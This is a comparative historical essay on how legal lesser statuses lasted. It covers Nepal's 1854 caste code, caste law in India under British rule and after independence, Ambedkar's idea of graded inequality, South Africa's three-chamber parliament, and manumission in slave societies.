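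The Alaska Court of Appeals threw out Smith's indictment on 4 September 2026, finding that prosecutors had given the grand jury the wrong definition of "intentionally" and that a trooper had summarised her interview inaccurately. KYUK's *Appeals court tosses indictment of Whittier woman charged with voter misconduct* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Marjorie Allard's view that Smith "may have honestly and in good faith believed" she was doing nothing wrong. A week later the state dropped all eleven cases because it could not prove that the defendants had knowingly broken the law. The outcome protects people who make honest mistakes, but American Samoans still cannot vote in Alaska unless they naturalise.

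### Civilising and self-rule

Defenders of French rule claimed that France was civilising its subjects, who could earn citizenship by becoming more French. They presented the lesser status as a temporary condition that education would end. The lists of 1919 and 1944 turned this idea into requirements for citizenship, such as diplomas, medals and government jobs. French practice suggests that a lack of education was not the reason for the lesser status. Parliament made the children of Spanish and Italian immigrants citizens without asking about their schooling, while Catholic converts of Muslim descent had to wait for the government's approval.

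Defenders of American Samoa's present status, including politicians whom the islanders elected, argue that a people should decide for itself whether to risk its land and customs. Their case does not depend on Samoans being unready for anything. Because the islanders elected some of them, they have a much better claim to speak for the people affected than Algeria's settler deputies had. But the islands' government does not answer to Samoans who have settled in the states, and the present status burdens those Samoans most. They include Fitisemanu, who could not vote in Utah, and Smith, who faced prison in Alaska.

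French officials had also used the language of respect. They cited the 1830 promise to protect Islam as a reason to keep Muslims under separate personal law, and then cited that separate law as a reason to deny them the vote. But Muslim reformers asked to become citizens while keeping their law, and settlers blocked them, whereas American Samoa's elected leaders opposed automatic citizenship.

Both countries had shown that citizenship could be combined with separate local laws, France in the Senegalese towns and the United States in the Northern Marianas, where Congress approved an agreement that included both citizenship and protection for local land ownership. Congress could offer American Samoa similar terms, although the territory's one delegate in the House of Representatives could not vote on final passage of the bill.

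## Caste in the law of Nepal and India

In Nepal, which no European power colonised, the government wrote religious rank directly into state law.

*Castes* are hereditary groups whose members traditionally marry one another, and Hindu tradition ranks them largely by ritual purity. *Caste, Class and Stratification in India* (Deshpande, 2026) distinguishes two systems that are both called caste in English. The older one, *varna*, has four ranks: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Outside these ranks were people whom the others treated as untouchable because their hereditary work involved waste, dead animals or corpses. The other system is *jati*, the local caste a person belongs to in everyday life. There are perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 jatis, and neighbours often dispute which varna a jati belongs to.

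### Nepal's code of 1854

Jang Bahadur Rana, the prime minister who had taken power from Nepal's king in 1846, issued the *Muluki Ain* ("law of the country") on 6 January 1854. It ran to almost 700 pages. The approving council's 219 signers were mostly high-caste men, according to Pokharel's *Book Review* (2020) of the anthropologist András Höfer's study of the code. Khatiwoda, Cubelic and Michaels (2021) suggest in *The Mulukī Ain of 1854* that a single Hindu code helped to unify a fragmented country while strengthening its traditional social structures.

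Höfer sorted the castes in the code into five tiers. The examples below come from Cubelic, Khatiwoda and Michaels, in *Editions and Translations of Selected Articles from the Ain of 1854*.

| Tier | Examples | Could higher castes accept their water? | Could the state enslave them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers of the sacred thread | Brahmins, Rajputs, Chetris | Yes | No |
| Non-enslavable alcohol-drinkers | Magars, Gurungs | Yes | No |
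| Enslavable alcohol-drinkers | Chepangs, Kumals, Tibetan-speaking groups | Generally yes | Yes |
| Water-unacceptable but touchable | Muslims, butchers, washermen, Europeans | No | Generally yes |
| Untouchable | Blacksmiths, leatherworkers, tailors | No | Yes |

A Brahmin could take water from the alcohol-drinking castes but could not eat rice they had boiled. If he ate it, he could lose his caste, and so could relatives who kept eating with him. The state prosecuted people who hid such a lapse. A high-caste person who touched an untouchable had to be sprinkled with water to become pure again.

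Nepal's lawmakers forced several local caste systems into a single written ranking, whereas elsewhere it can be hard to show that lesser statuses formed one. Among the Newars of the Kathmandu Valley, some metalworking castes ranked high, while the code put the blacksmiths of the hills among the untouchables. The code also ranked Europeans, although the sources disagree about where. Khatiwoda's *Documented Evidence Relating to the Implementation of the Mulukī Ain* cites a passage that makes Christians untouchable, not merely water-unacceptable.

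### Penalties by caste

The code punished a man who sold his wife according to his own caste.

- A thread-wearer lost his share of the family property. If the sale had cost his wife her caste, he lost his own as well.
- A man from a non-enslavable alcohol-drinking caste paid a fine of 540 rupees.
- A man from an enslavable alcohol-drinking caste paid 360 rupees, as did a Muslim.
- A man from any other water-unacceptable or untouchable caste became a slave.

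These were heavy fines, since the code valued a male slave aged 12 to 40 at 100 rupees. They also varied with the wife's caste, so a person who knowingly witnessed the deed of sale paid up to 360 rupees if she came from a thread-wearing caste but only 20 if she was untouchable.

Another such offence involved alcohol. Bajracharya and Michaels, in *Introduction*, quote a rule that anyone who knowingly gave a thread-wearer an alcoholic drink would lose his property and his freedom. If the thread-wearer had lied about his caste to get the drink, the giver went unpunished and the drinker dropped to an alcohol-drinking caste. High-caste people risked losing rank for something their neighbours did every day, though Pokharel notes that Brahmins usually lost only a little rank.

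A wronged husband generally had the right to kill his wife's lover and could be fined for "unmanliness" if he did not use it. Freed slaves and their descendants did not have this right.

### Whom the state could enslave

Lawmakers banned the enslavement of Brahmins and Rajputs in 1803. The 1854 code protected all thread-wearers and non-enslavable alcohol-drinkers, and a thread-wearer kept this protection even in disgrace. For example, a Brahmin demoted to an untouchable caste for sleeping with an untouchable woman stayed free even if he then committed a crime for which members of his new caste would be enslaved. A creditor who took him as a bondservant lost the debt and paid a fine of the same amount. In Waldron's terms, the exemption belonged to a kind of person, since a man kept it by birth even after he lost his rank.

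The code also restricted how people became slaves. It barred creditors from enslaving debtors but still let them hold debtors as bondservants, and it fined parents who sold their children. New enslavement became mainly a punishment for people from enslavable castes and below, for crimes such as theft, arson, rape, deliberately polluting a high-caste person, or sex with a high-caste woman. The new slave went to the local official or, on a private estate, to the landlord, so the state and landowners gained the labour. Cubelic and colleagues are unsure whether the lawmakers wanted slavery to look like deserved punishment or wanted to keep taxpaying peasants out of landlords' hands.

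The rules were not followed everywhere. Bajracharya and Michaels found deeds from after 1854, most of them from outside the Kathmandu Valley, in which owners still sold, shared out or pledged children.

A slave could become free if the owner agreed, or if a court found that the owner had abandoned the slave during an illness or committed some other extreme cruelty. Slaves who fled to the districts of Surkhet and Morang also became free, because the government wanted farmers there. But most freed slaves joined the Gharti, a caste whose members could be enslaved, and calling a free person a Gharti was a punishable insult. The stigma lasted for generations in Nepal, whereas in Rome a freed woman's later children were freeborn citizens.

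Kings and ministers moved some groups up in rank, although Nepali Times' *Two books* describes the code as unchanged for more than a century. In 1836 a royal order banned the enslavement of Magars in part of western Nepal. Officials revived the practice ten years later, and the code then ended it. In 1863 the king exempted the Limbu, an eastern hill people, and the enslavable Newar castes from enslavement. Groups ranked below those exempted could still be enslaved.

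Prime Minister Chandra Shamsher abolished slavery in 1925, but the caste tiers stayed in the code until 1963.

### Manu and the Indian courts

India had no equivalent of the Muluki Ain. The *Manusmriti*, or *Laws of Manu*, is the text most often cited as its caste code. Scholars date this Sanskrit work to between the fourth century BC and the second century AD. Its penalties also depended on rank. A Kshatriya who defamed a Brahmin was to pay 100 panas (a coin) and a Vaishya 150 or 200, while a Shudra was to suffer bodily punishment. A Brahmin owed 50 panas for defaming a Kshatriya, 25 for a Vaishya and 12 for a Shudra. Fines for theft rose with rank, and a Brahmin owed at least eight times as much as a Shudra.

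These verses are poor evidence of what courts did. On adultery, the *Manusmriti* first prescribes that dogs should devour the woman and that the man should burn on an iron bed, but a few verses later it sets a fine, and a judge could not have applied both. Brahmin scholars wrote it as a statement of how society ought to work, while most disputes went to local assemblies and caste councils, which followed custom and could expel a member. Some rulers did use state power to uphold caste rules, including the Peshwas, Brahmin ministers who governed much of western India in the eighteenth century.

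British officials gave the Sanskrit texts a wider role. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the East India Company's governor in Bengal, ordered the courts to follow Hindu texts in Hindus' disputes over inheritance, marriage and caste. In 1794 William Jones, a British judge, published an English translation of Manu that judges who could not read Sanskrit could consult.

### How British law hardened caste and loosened it

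To apply family law, judges had to decide which varna people belonged to. Under the rules the courts used, a Shudra's son by a long-term concubine could inherit a share of his father's estate, but such a son in the three upper varnas could claim only maintenance. A lawsuit over a family's land could therefore depend on the rank of its whole jati. In 1884 the Calcutta High Court classed the Kayasthas of Bihar, a caste of scribes and officials, as Shudras, but in the 1920s judges in Patna decided that they were not. Judges also refused to recognise many marriages between castes.

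The courts enforced some exclusions as property rights. In 1908 the Privy Council in London, then India's final court of appeal, upheld an order keeping the Nadars, a southern caste of palm-tappers and traders, out of a temple at Kamudi.

Criminal law in India moved towards equality. The East India Company had exempted Brahmins in Benares from the death penalty, but it dropped the exemption in 1817. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 set the same penalties for everyone, six years after Nepal had graded them by caste.

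The Caste Disabilities Removal Act of 1850 made it easier to leave a caste. Before then, a Hindu merchant's son whose caste expelled him for becoming a Christian could lose his inheritance under Hindu law as the courts applied it. The act barred courts from enforcing any law or custom that took away property or inheritance because someone had changed religion or lost caste. Hindu petitioners in Bengal and Madras protested that it rewarded conversion. The act did not open wells or temples to untouchables who stayed in their caste.

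The *Criminal Tribes Act* of 1871 did the opposite, attaching a legal penalty to birth.

1. A provincial government decided that a "tribe, gang or class" was addicted to serious crime, and asked the Governor-General for permission to declare it a criminal tribe.
2. Once the government had published the declaration, no court could question it.
3. Magistrates registered the members, who had to report to the authorities.
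4. The government could confine the tribe to one area, and a member found outside it without a pass faced prison, a fine or a whipping.

British officials defended the Criminal Tribes Act, first passed in 1871, by arguing that since Indian castes handed down trades, some must also hand down crime. They could register a child born into a listed group even if the child had committed no crime. The first version covered parts of northern India, and later versions covered all of British India. India's parliament repealed the act in 1952, after independence, though many states replaced it with laws against individual "habitual offenders".

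The census made caste more rigid, though less directly. Officials published a ranking of castes by province in 1901, and it provoked so much protest that they abandoned ranking in 1911. Many of the protests came from caste associations that wanted a higher rank. The 1931 census counted 277 "exterior castes", the official name for untouchables, and put them at 10.1 per cent of the population.

Caste existed before British rule, though these measures changed it. Deshpande cites genetic evidence that people in India mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago and have rarely married outside their groups since.

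### Ambedkar on graded inequality

B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer and economist born into an untouchable caste, later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. He wanted to explain why a system that injured so many people had so few united opponents. *The Hindu and His Belief in Caste* contrasts ordinary inequality with what Ambedkar calls *graded inequality*.

1. Where there are only two classes, high and low, everyone in the low class has the same grievance. They can combine, and none of them has a reason to preserve the system.
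2. Caste has many levels. The Kshatriyas resent the Brahmins, the Vaishyas resent both, and the Shudras resent all three.
3. Each group also has someone beneath it. A Kshatriya who joined forces with Vaishyas and Shudras to bring down the Brahmins might end up as their equal.
4. Each group therefore wants to pull down those above without raising those below, and no general alliance forms. Only the untouchables, at the bottom, have no privilege to defend.

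Ambedkar added that untouchability gave other Hindus, especially poor ones, someone to look down on. This was one reason he rejected the moderate reformers' plan to end untouchability but keep caste. Another was that ordinary Hindus already refused to eat with or marry people of other castes, and would ask why they should give up the bar on touch if they could keep the other two.

Ambedkar thought caste was especially hard to remove because Hindus believed that their scriptures required it. In December 1935 a society of high-caste reformers in Lahore, founded to break up caste, pressed him to preside over its conference the following spring. According to *The Annihilation of Caste* (Ambedkar, 1936), one organiser read the draft of his speech and asked him to leave out at least the word "Veda", the name of the oldest Hindu scriptures. Ambedkar refused to change a comma. The society cancelled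 the conference, and he printed the speech himself. Mohandas Gandhi, who opposed untouchability, published a reply defending varna as a useful division of labour. Ambedkar answered that caste divided the labourers, since it assigned people work by birth, whether or not the work suited them.

The history of caste law supports much of Ambedkar's argument. Castes that objected to the 1901 census often asked for a higher rank, and the Limbu rose out of the enslavable tier while others remained in it. But he went too far in calling a common attack on caste impossible. The nineteenth-century reformer Jotiba Phule used the word *Bahujan*, "the majority", to unite Shudras and untouchables, and political parties have won elections under that name. In 2007 the Bahujan Samaj Party won the state of Uttar Pradesh with support from both Brahmins and *Dalits*, the name many former untouchables now use for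 themselves. That alliance may still fit his reasoning, because it joined the top and bottom of the ranking, where neither side had to fear suddenly becoming the other's equal.

Real rankings are also less tidy than his ladder. Brahmins come first in ritual purity everywhere, but in many villages a landowning caste holds the power, and neighbouring jatis disagree about which of them is higher. His argument holds despite such disagreement, because a group needs only to believe that it ranks above another to have something to lose.

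### Abolition in law

India's constitution took effect in January 1950. Article 17 reads: "'Untouchability' is abolished and its practice in any form is forbidden." It makes it a crime to enforce any disability arising from untouchability. Unlike the equal protection clause of the American Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains state governments, Article 17 also binds private people, such as a shopkeeper or the owner of a well. The drafters did not abolish caste itself, though Ambedkar had thought that necessary in 1936.

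India's Parliament passed the Untouchability (Offences) Act in 1955. Anyone who kept a person out of a shop or temple because of untouchability faced up to six months in prison or a fine of 500 rupees. Parliament toughened the penalties in 1976. Its reforms of Hindu inheritance law in the 1950s ended the separate rules for Shudras. An act of 1949 had already made marriages between Hindus of different castes valid.

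India passed a stronger law in 1989, the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act. *Scheduled Castes* is the official name for the formerly untouchable castes on a government list, and *Scheduled Tribes* are indigenous groups on another. The Act's offences include forcing someone to eat something inedible, parading them naked, taking over their land and fouling their water source, according to *Caste Hindus About a Colonial Distinction and its Legal Impact*. In March 2018 the Supreme Court, worried about false accusations, ordered officials to make preliminary checks before acting on complaints. Parliament reversed this within months, after large protests, and the court later withdrew its main directions. Police registered more than 57,000 crimes against Scheduled Castes in 2022, which shows that victims use the law, but the figure is a poor measure of how common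 the crimes are because many people never report them.

The constitution also reserved seats in legislatures. In 1932 the British government had offered the untouchables separate elections, in which they alone would choose some representatives. Gandhi fasted against the plan, and Ambedkar gave way. Under their agreement, the Poona Pact, untouchables gained more reserved seats, but all voters in the district would choose among the candidates. Independent India kept that method. Of the 543 elected seats in the lower house, 84 are for Scheduled Castes and 47 for Scheduled Tribes. A Dalit candidate in a reserved seat therefore usually needs votes from other castes to win, which was Ambedkar's objection to the method. In French Algeria, separate electoral colleges had kept Muslims' votes from counting equally, so the effect of separate elections depends partly on how many seats come with them.

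People on the two lists also have quotas totalling 22.5 per cent of government jobs and public university places. In the early 1990s the national government began reserving another 27 per cent of its posts for *Other Backward Classes*, a large group of castes that rank low but were not treated as untouchable. In 2019 Parliament added a 10 per cent quota for poorer people outside all these groups. Deshpande calls this in effect an upper-caste quota, because the groups that already had quotas cannot use it. She adds that it does not target the poor, since more than 95 per cent of the population falls below its income limit.

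Quotas require the state to keep recording caste and deciding who qualifies. The list of Scheduled Castes includes Hindu, Sikh and Buddhist Dalits but leaves out those who become Christians or Muslims. The government has defended this by arguing that untouchability belongs to Hinduism, so converts improve their position. Deshpande reports that Dalit Christians tend to be better off than Dalit Hindus, but Dalit Muslims are not. Dalits who convert to Christianity or Islam lose access to the quotas even though conversion does not reliably remove the stigma.

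Nepal's 1963 code dropped the penalties that varied with caste but did not make untouchability a crime. The 1990 constitution banned the practice, and a 2011 statute set prison terms for it in private as well as public places. Pokharel argues that the caste rules of the 1854 code survive as habits among people who have never read them. That is plausible, but the rules were older than the 1854 code, so the code alone cannot explain their survival.

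### Untouchability and caste gaps today

In the 2011–12 India Human Development Survey, about 30 per cent of households said that someone in them practised untouchability, according to Deshpande. The true share was probably higher, because people have reason to hide an illegal practice. Still, the answers seem to reflect behaviour, because Scheduled Caste households reported more untouchability in states where more of their neighbours admitted to it.

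Figures from the same survey, published in 2014, put the share at about 52 per cent among Brahmins, 24 per cent among other upper castes and 33 per cent among Other Backward Classes. About 15 per cent of Scheduled Caste households also admitted to it, since these castes rank one another too. This is much what Ambedkar would have expected, as the Other Backward Classes had a grievance against the castes above them, but a third of their households still kept Dalits at a distance.

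Untouchability may harm children directly. Deshpande and her colleague Rajesh Ramachandran found that Scheduled Caste children were more often stunted, or very short for their age, where more people practised untouchability. This is a correlation, and those places may differ in other ways. Across India, children from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes are 40 per cent more likely to be stunted than upper-caste children.

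Deshpande and Ramachandran tested the argument, made by some Indians, that poverty now matters more than caste. They compared poor Brahmins with Scheduled Caste households at every income level, using data from 2012, the most recent round available, and found that the poor Brahmins were better off on most measures. Forty per cent of the poor Brahmins called themselves poor, compared with 58 per cent of all Scheduled Caste respondents. Gaps in basic schooling have narrowed over the decades, but the gaps in higher education between upper castes and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes have widened, and degrees lead to the best jobs.

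Marriage has changed least. Only about 5 per cent of Indians report marrying outside their caste, a share unchanged since the 1960s, although the law has allowed such marriages throughout that time. Deshpande is also studying more than 16,000 English-language marriage advertisements from 2024 and 2025. In her preliminary results, 22 per cent of the advertisements said that caste was no bar, but only about 6 per cent said so without giving the advertiser's own caste.

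### Caste rules in prisons

Some Indian state governments were still assigning prison work by caste in the 2020s. Sukanya Shantha, a journalist who had investigated Indian prisons, petitioned the Supreme Court to strike down rules in their manuals. Under West Bengal's manual, officials were to choose sweepers from the Mether or Hari castes, or from other castes that did such work outside prison, and to have prisoners of a "suitable caste" cook the food. A rule in Uttar Pradesh spared some convicts "degrading or menial" duties unless they came from a caste used to performing them.

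On 3 October 2024 the court held these rules unconstitutional, citing the guarantees of equality and dignity, Article 17, and the ban on forced labour. The judges reasoned that assigning cleaning to low castes and cooking to high castes was itself a form of untouchability. They ordered the states to revise their manuals within three months and to delete the caste column from prisoners' registers.

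The court also addressed remnants of the Criminal Tribes Act. Some manuals still treated members of "wandering" tribes, or tribes once classed as criminal, as habitual offenders regardless of their own records. The judges ordered officials to apply that label only as defined in state legislation, and told police not to arrest members of these communities arbitrarily.

At the end of December 2024, India's home ministry added a ban on caste discrimination to its model prison manual and model prison law. The states are responsible for prisons, so the ministry's text binds a prison only if its state has adopted it.

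## What kept the lesser statuses in place

The briefest of these lesser statuses, the three-fifths clause, lasted more than 75 years, and coverture lasted for centuries. The table shows who ran each status, who gained from it and how people could leave it.

| Case | Who did the classifying | Who gained | Main justification | Exit routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian metics | The citizens' Assembly | Citizens, through taxes, trade and military service | Descent from Athenian parents | A vote of the Assembly, which was rare |
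| Roman slaves and freed slaves | Owners, within limits set by lawmakers | Owners, who became patrons | The owner's property rights | Manumission, then several routes from Junian Latin to citizen |
| Slave codes of English America | Colonial assemblies, later state legislatures and courts | Slave owners, and poorer white colonists, who gained rank | Religion at first, then race | Manumission, which Virginia's lawmakers kept narrowing |
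| Three-fifths clause | State slave law, with a ratio fixed by the Constitutional Convention | Voters in slave states | Slaves were both persons and property | Freedom under state law, after which a person counted in full |
| Coverture | Common-law judges | Husbands | Unity, protection and consent | The husband's death, and occasionally divorce or his banishment |
| Colonial subjects in Algeria | The French government and local officials | European settlers | Muslims' separate personal law | Individual application, and grants to whole groups |
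| Caste law in Nepal and India | Nepal's rulers; in India, caste councils and later British judges | Higher castes and landowners | Ritual purity and scripture | Promotion of a whole caste, with almost nothing for individuals |

### Profit, and who made the rules

Profit is an obvious reason these statuses lasted, since some group gained from every one of them. Lawmakers sometimes admitted this, as when Virginia's assembly assured owners that baptism would not free their slaves. But profit explains some rules badly. Virginia's lawmakers forced freed people to leave even though employers could have hired them, and Athens sold metics into slavery for not paying a small tax.

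*Slavery and Social Death* (Patterson, 1982), a comparative study of slavery around the world, describes the relation between owner and slave as parasitism, a term from biology. A parasite may destroy a host it needs only a little, or do little harm to one it depends on completely. The damage a lesser status did is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone gained from it or how hard they would fight to keep it.

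People with full standing also had competing interests. Under coverture, a husband controlled his wife's property, but his creditors could take it, and if he had daughters who married, their husbands would control their property.

Those who benefited from others' lesser status held their gains most securely when the gains included political power. The three-fifths clause gave slave states extra seats in Congress, and those states could then block any amendment to repeal it. Settler deputies protected their position in Algeria in much the same way. But the legislatures that let wives own property were all male, so groups that controlled the law did not always use it to keep their advantages. American Samoa fits the pattern least, because the islanders' own elected leaders defend the lesser status as a protection for family land.

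### Groups in the middle

Ambedkar thought caste survived because every group but the lowest had someone beneath it and so had something to lose. *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality* (Hominh 2024, *Philosophers' Imprint*) turns this into a general account of how unjust systems last.

Most real systems of oppression contain several ranks. In graded inequality, each group has different rights, privileges and duties towards the others, and its rank depends on how close it is to the norm that the highest group sets. Many philosophers instead describe oppression as a relation between two groups, such as men and women or owners and workers. Hominh grants that this model is often useful, since groups form in opposition to one another and a single opponent makes a good political target.

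*Group interest* helps keep this structure in place. A group in the middle benefits from standing above someone else, but only as long as the ranking lasts. Hominh does not call this the group's true interest, because Shudras, the lowest of the four varnas, would be far better off without caste. But it is more than a mistaken belief, because it comes with the group's position, whether or not anyone in the group thinks about it. It can show up as pride in one's rank or relief at not being at the bottom. Ambedkar claimed that Shudras committed most of the violence against untouchables who broke caste rules, and he called them the Brahmins' police force.

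The other mechanism is *affective misdirection*. Feelings that might have driven people to attack the whole system go instead into rivalry within it. Hominh gives two examples:

- **Hope.** People hope to rise within the ranking, alone or as a group, and a ranking has to survive for anyone to rise in it. Irish and southern European immigrants to the United States gradually gained acceptance as white, which left the line between white and Black in place.
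- **Anger.** People direct anger at other groups in the ranking. Some of it goes downwards, as when workers blame immigrants for lost jobs, and some goes upwards, as when Black residents of Los Angeles attacked Korean shopkeepers in 1992. Groups in the middle also resent one another.

The account extends to class and race. Skilled workers, for example, have sometimes resisted unions for the lowest paid because they feared losing their own bargaining position. In 1854, a California court placed Chinese people in an existing racial ranking. George Hall, a white man, had been convicted of murder on the testimony of Chinese witnesses. State law barred Black people from testifying, and Hall's lawyers successfully argued that "black" in the law meant everyone who was not white. Hominh notes that many Americans today place Asian Americans close to white people in that ranking.

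Ranks outside caste are much less clear, and a group may stand high on one measure and low on another. Marta the baker and the citizen's wife, for example, each had a right the other lacked. Hominh answers this objection by saying that caste serves as an idealised model, like the frictionless plane in physics, and that each measure can have its own ranking. Unclear boundaries may even help a system to last, because neighbouring groups then compete over who stands higher.

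Good examples of group interest include the white servants whom Virginia's code of 1705 kept above every Black person, and the many households in India's Other Backward Classes that admitted to practising untouchability. But Hominh illustrates the mechanisms without testing whether systems with more ranks last longer.

Coverture is a difficult case for the theory because it lasted for centuries with no stable group between husbands and wives. The theory could be stretched to cover coverture by counting the servants or slaves beneath many wives, but the theory would then fit nearly every case, since almost any group has somebody beneath it in some respect.

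Middle groups do not always protect their rank. Dhanda (2022), in *Collective Action against Graded Inequality*, accepts that the psychology of caste prevents solidarity, but thinks people can resolve the divisions between those who put caste first and those who put class first.

### South Africa's three chambers

In the 1980s, South Africa's government tested the loyalty of two groups that ranked between white people and Africans. Under apartheid, the system of racial rule, it classified everyone by race, and only white people could vote for parliament. The constitution of 1983 added a chamber for "Coloured" people, the official term for people of mixed race, and another for Indians. Africans, nearly three quarters of the population, got no chamber. White voters approved the constitution in a referendum in November 1983, but the government held no referendum for Coloured or Indian people.

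The new chambers had little power. Whites kept 160 of the 280 seats, and the majority party in the white chamber would in effect choose the president. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *South African legislative shift stumbles*, the government refused to repeal the law that segregated housing, and the new members could not use the white members' dining room.

The United Democratic Front (UDF), a coalition of trade unions, churches, student groups and other bodies, called for a boycott of the August 1984 elections. The population and seat figures below come from The Christian Science Monitor. Most of the turnout figures come from *election boycott campaign*, an article in *Focus*, a bulletin that sympathised with the boycott.

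| Group | People | Seats | Eligible voters who registered | Registered voters who voted (official) | Eligible voters who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.6 million | 160 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Coloured | 2.8 million | 80 | 65% | just over 30% | 17.5–20% |
| Indian | 0.8 million | 40 | 89% | 20.3% | 17–18% |
| African | over 20 million | 0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The lower figures in the last column are the ones the bulletin printed, and the higher ones come from multiplying the two columns before it. The difference hardly matters, because at least four out of five eligible people stayed away on either figure.

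Some of those who did not vote may have been afraid or uninterested. The internal affairs minister, F. W. de Klerk, partly blamed intimidation for the low turnout, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Police detained or arrested more than 200 people in the week of the elections, and some white opposition politicians thought this show of force had won sympathy for the boycott. Turnout was much higher in the countryside than in the towns around Cape Town, where it fell below 10 per cent of registered voters in some districts.

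Other evidence points to real opposition. More than 630,000 Coloured pupils and students stayed out of class on their group's polling day, although South African History Online's *tricameral parliament 1983 1984* notes that workers did not strike. In a 1984 leaflet, APDUSA, a smaller opposition group, called the new parliament a "dummy institution" and placed it in a long line of powerless councils the government had set up for Africans, Coloureds and Indians. Boycotts of such bodies were already familiar. Only 21 per cent of voters had turned out for the Black local elections of 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rightists Gain in S. African Local Voting*.

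The UDF objected above all to the exclusion of Africans, so it asked Coloured and Indian voters to refuse a privilege on behalf of the people below them. Ambedkar had doubted that groups in a graded system would do this. The coalition claimed 600 member organisations and 3 million individuals, according to South African History Online's *22 August 1984*, and its protests continued until the government declared a state of emergency in 1985. The elections were only one cause of the unrest, but the new tier did not calm it.

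Hominh could answer that Coloured and Indian South Africans had a group interest in the new chambers whether or not they acted on it. That answer is consistent with the theory, but it means we cannot use the theory to predict when a middle group will defend its rank.

People may have refused the offer of a parliamentary chamber partly because of how it was designed. When Nepal's king exempted the Limbu from enslavement, they benefited without having to do anything. A parliamentary chamber needed voters, so people could easily reject it in public by not voting. The offer also left the housing and marriage laws unchanged, so anyone who turned it down gave up very little.

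### Freedom as a reward

Patterson thinks that the hope of freedom made slavery stronger in most slave societies, because slaves wanted freedom so badly that owners could get years of good work out of them by offering it. An owner who freed a slave presented it as a gift, even if the slave had paid, because in law the money had belonged to the owner all along. The freed person then owed the owner gratitude, and often labour. The owner could buy a replacement with the payment, keep the freed person as a loyal dependant, or both. Patterson concludes that manumission "reinforced the master-slave relationship" and that no slaveholding class ever lost by it.

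Several of his examples show how much owners could extract:

- At Delphi in Greece, freedom cost about 400 drachmas at the end of the third century BC, enough to feed a poor peasant family for more than three years. Some parents bought their own freedom and left their children in slavery.
- In Bursa, in what is now Turkey, owners promised skilled silk weavers their freedom after they had produced a set number of yards of brocade.
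- In Athens, former owners sued about fifty freed slaves a year for disobedience between 340 and 320 BC.

Slavery also lasted in places where owners rarely freed anyone. Patterson lists the American South, the British and French Caribbean in the eighteenth century, and the Dutch colony of Surinam. Plantation slaves were expensive to replace, and most had little chance to earn money. Owners relied on physical punishment, with small rewards such as a better job or days off to grow their own food. Many owners in the American South thought free Black people set slaves a bad example, and several states ordered freed people to leave.

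Manumission was therefore not necessary to keep slavery going. Patterson accepts this and treats the plantation societies as exceptions, but they included some of the largest slave systems in the modern world. A narrower version of his claim is better supported, that where owners did offer freedom, it seldom weakened slavery. In Cuba, for example, the slave population grew enormously while slaves could buy their freedom.

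His findings also suggest that owners often freed slaves for reasons unrelated to loyalty. He coded information on 66 slaveholding societies and compared it with detailed histories of the largest systems. Outside small societies organised around kinship, manumission rose most reliably after economic slumps and wars. In a slump, an owner with money tied up in slaves could recover some of it by selling them their freedom. In wartime, governments needed soldiers. Buenos Aires freed 84 slaves for fighting the British in 1806 and 1807, nearly a third of all those freed in the city in those years.

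Slaves also had purposes of their own. Brown (2009, *American Historical Review*) criticizes historians for following Patterson's idea of slavery as "social death" too readily. He cites a funeral aboard the ship *Hudibras* as evidence that enslaved people rebuilt a social world among themselves. A woman who saved for her freedom may have wanted to buy her mother's freedom, whatever her owner hoped to gain.

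Outside slavery, how easily people could leave a status doesn't predict how long it lasted. Junian Latins had half a dozen ways to become citizens, and their status survived for about five centuries. Few Muslims in Algeria ever became citizens by applying, and their lesser status ended about eighty years after France first let them apply.

### Birth

A status that passes from parent to child continues at no cost to the people who benefit from it. Under Virginia's law of 1662, owners gained new slaves by birth, without buying them. Roman owners gained slaves the same way, but when they freed a woman, her later children were born free. Coverture continued through marriage, since each wedding placed another wife under the same rules.

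Officials often struggled to check descent, though it was supposed to be easy. Euxitheos had to defend his parentage before an Athenian jury, and judges in Calcutta and Patna disagreed about which varna the Kayasthas belonged to. In the American South, the legal presumption that a Black person was a slave spared courts most of this work.

Birth mattered most after people left the lesser status. In medieval western Norway, according to Patterson, freed slaves and their descendants stayed dependent on the former owner's family for four generations, and others regarded them as stained until the fifth generation. In the eighteenth century, a book published with the French government's approval called for contempt towards the descendants of Black people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, until the sixth generation. Among the Ibo of Nigeria, people still stigmatised the descendants of slaves dedicated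 to a cult when Patterson was writing.

Across the societies studied, freed people were treated more harshly where owners and slaves were visibly of different races, but this difference had little to do with how many slaves owners freed. The American evidence fits this pattern. Racial rules kept free Black Virginians near the bottom of society, but the price of slaves and the demand for plantation labour better explain why so few people became free.

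### New reasons for old rules

Defenders of several of these statuses kept the rules but changed their reasons for them. Virginia's lawmakers first cited religion and later race. Defenders of coverture first cited the unity of husband and wife, and later the fear that a wife with money would leave. In Algeria, Vichy took the vote from Jews even though they already lived under French civil law, the supposed condition for having it.

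This suggests that the statuses did not depend on the reasons given for them. But those reasons still mattered in court, where Elizabeth Key could cite her baptism in her suit for freedom. When a justification failed, lawmakers who wanted to keep the status had to notice the gap in the law and close it.

Defenders of slavery may have been sincere. Patterson believes that almost all slaveholders thought their slaves depended on them, although the dependence ran mostly the other way. When John Adger, a southern Presbyterian minister, told slaveholders that "we also belong to them", meaning the slaves, nearly all rejected even that. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder was unusually frank, remarking that "we use other people's feet when we go out" and that Romans of his class kept only their pleasures for themselves.

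New justifications for lesser status worked best when only people with full standing had to accept them. Virginia's assembly did not need slaves to accept its racial justification for slavery. South Africa's government presented its three-chamber parliament as power-sharing, but it also needed Coloured and Indian voters to accept that justification, and most of them did not vote.

### What seven famous cases can show

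These comparisons are seriously limited because there are only seven cases for five explanations, and most cases fit several explanations at once. Virginia had profit, a middle tier of poor white people, hereditary status and changing justifications for it, so its history alone cannot show which mattered most.

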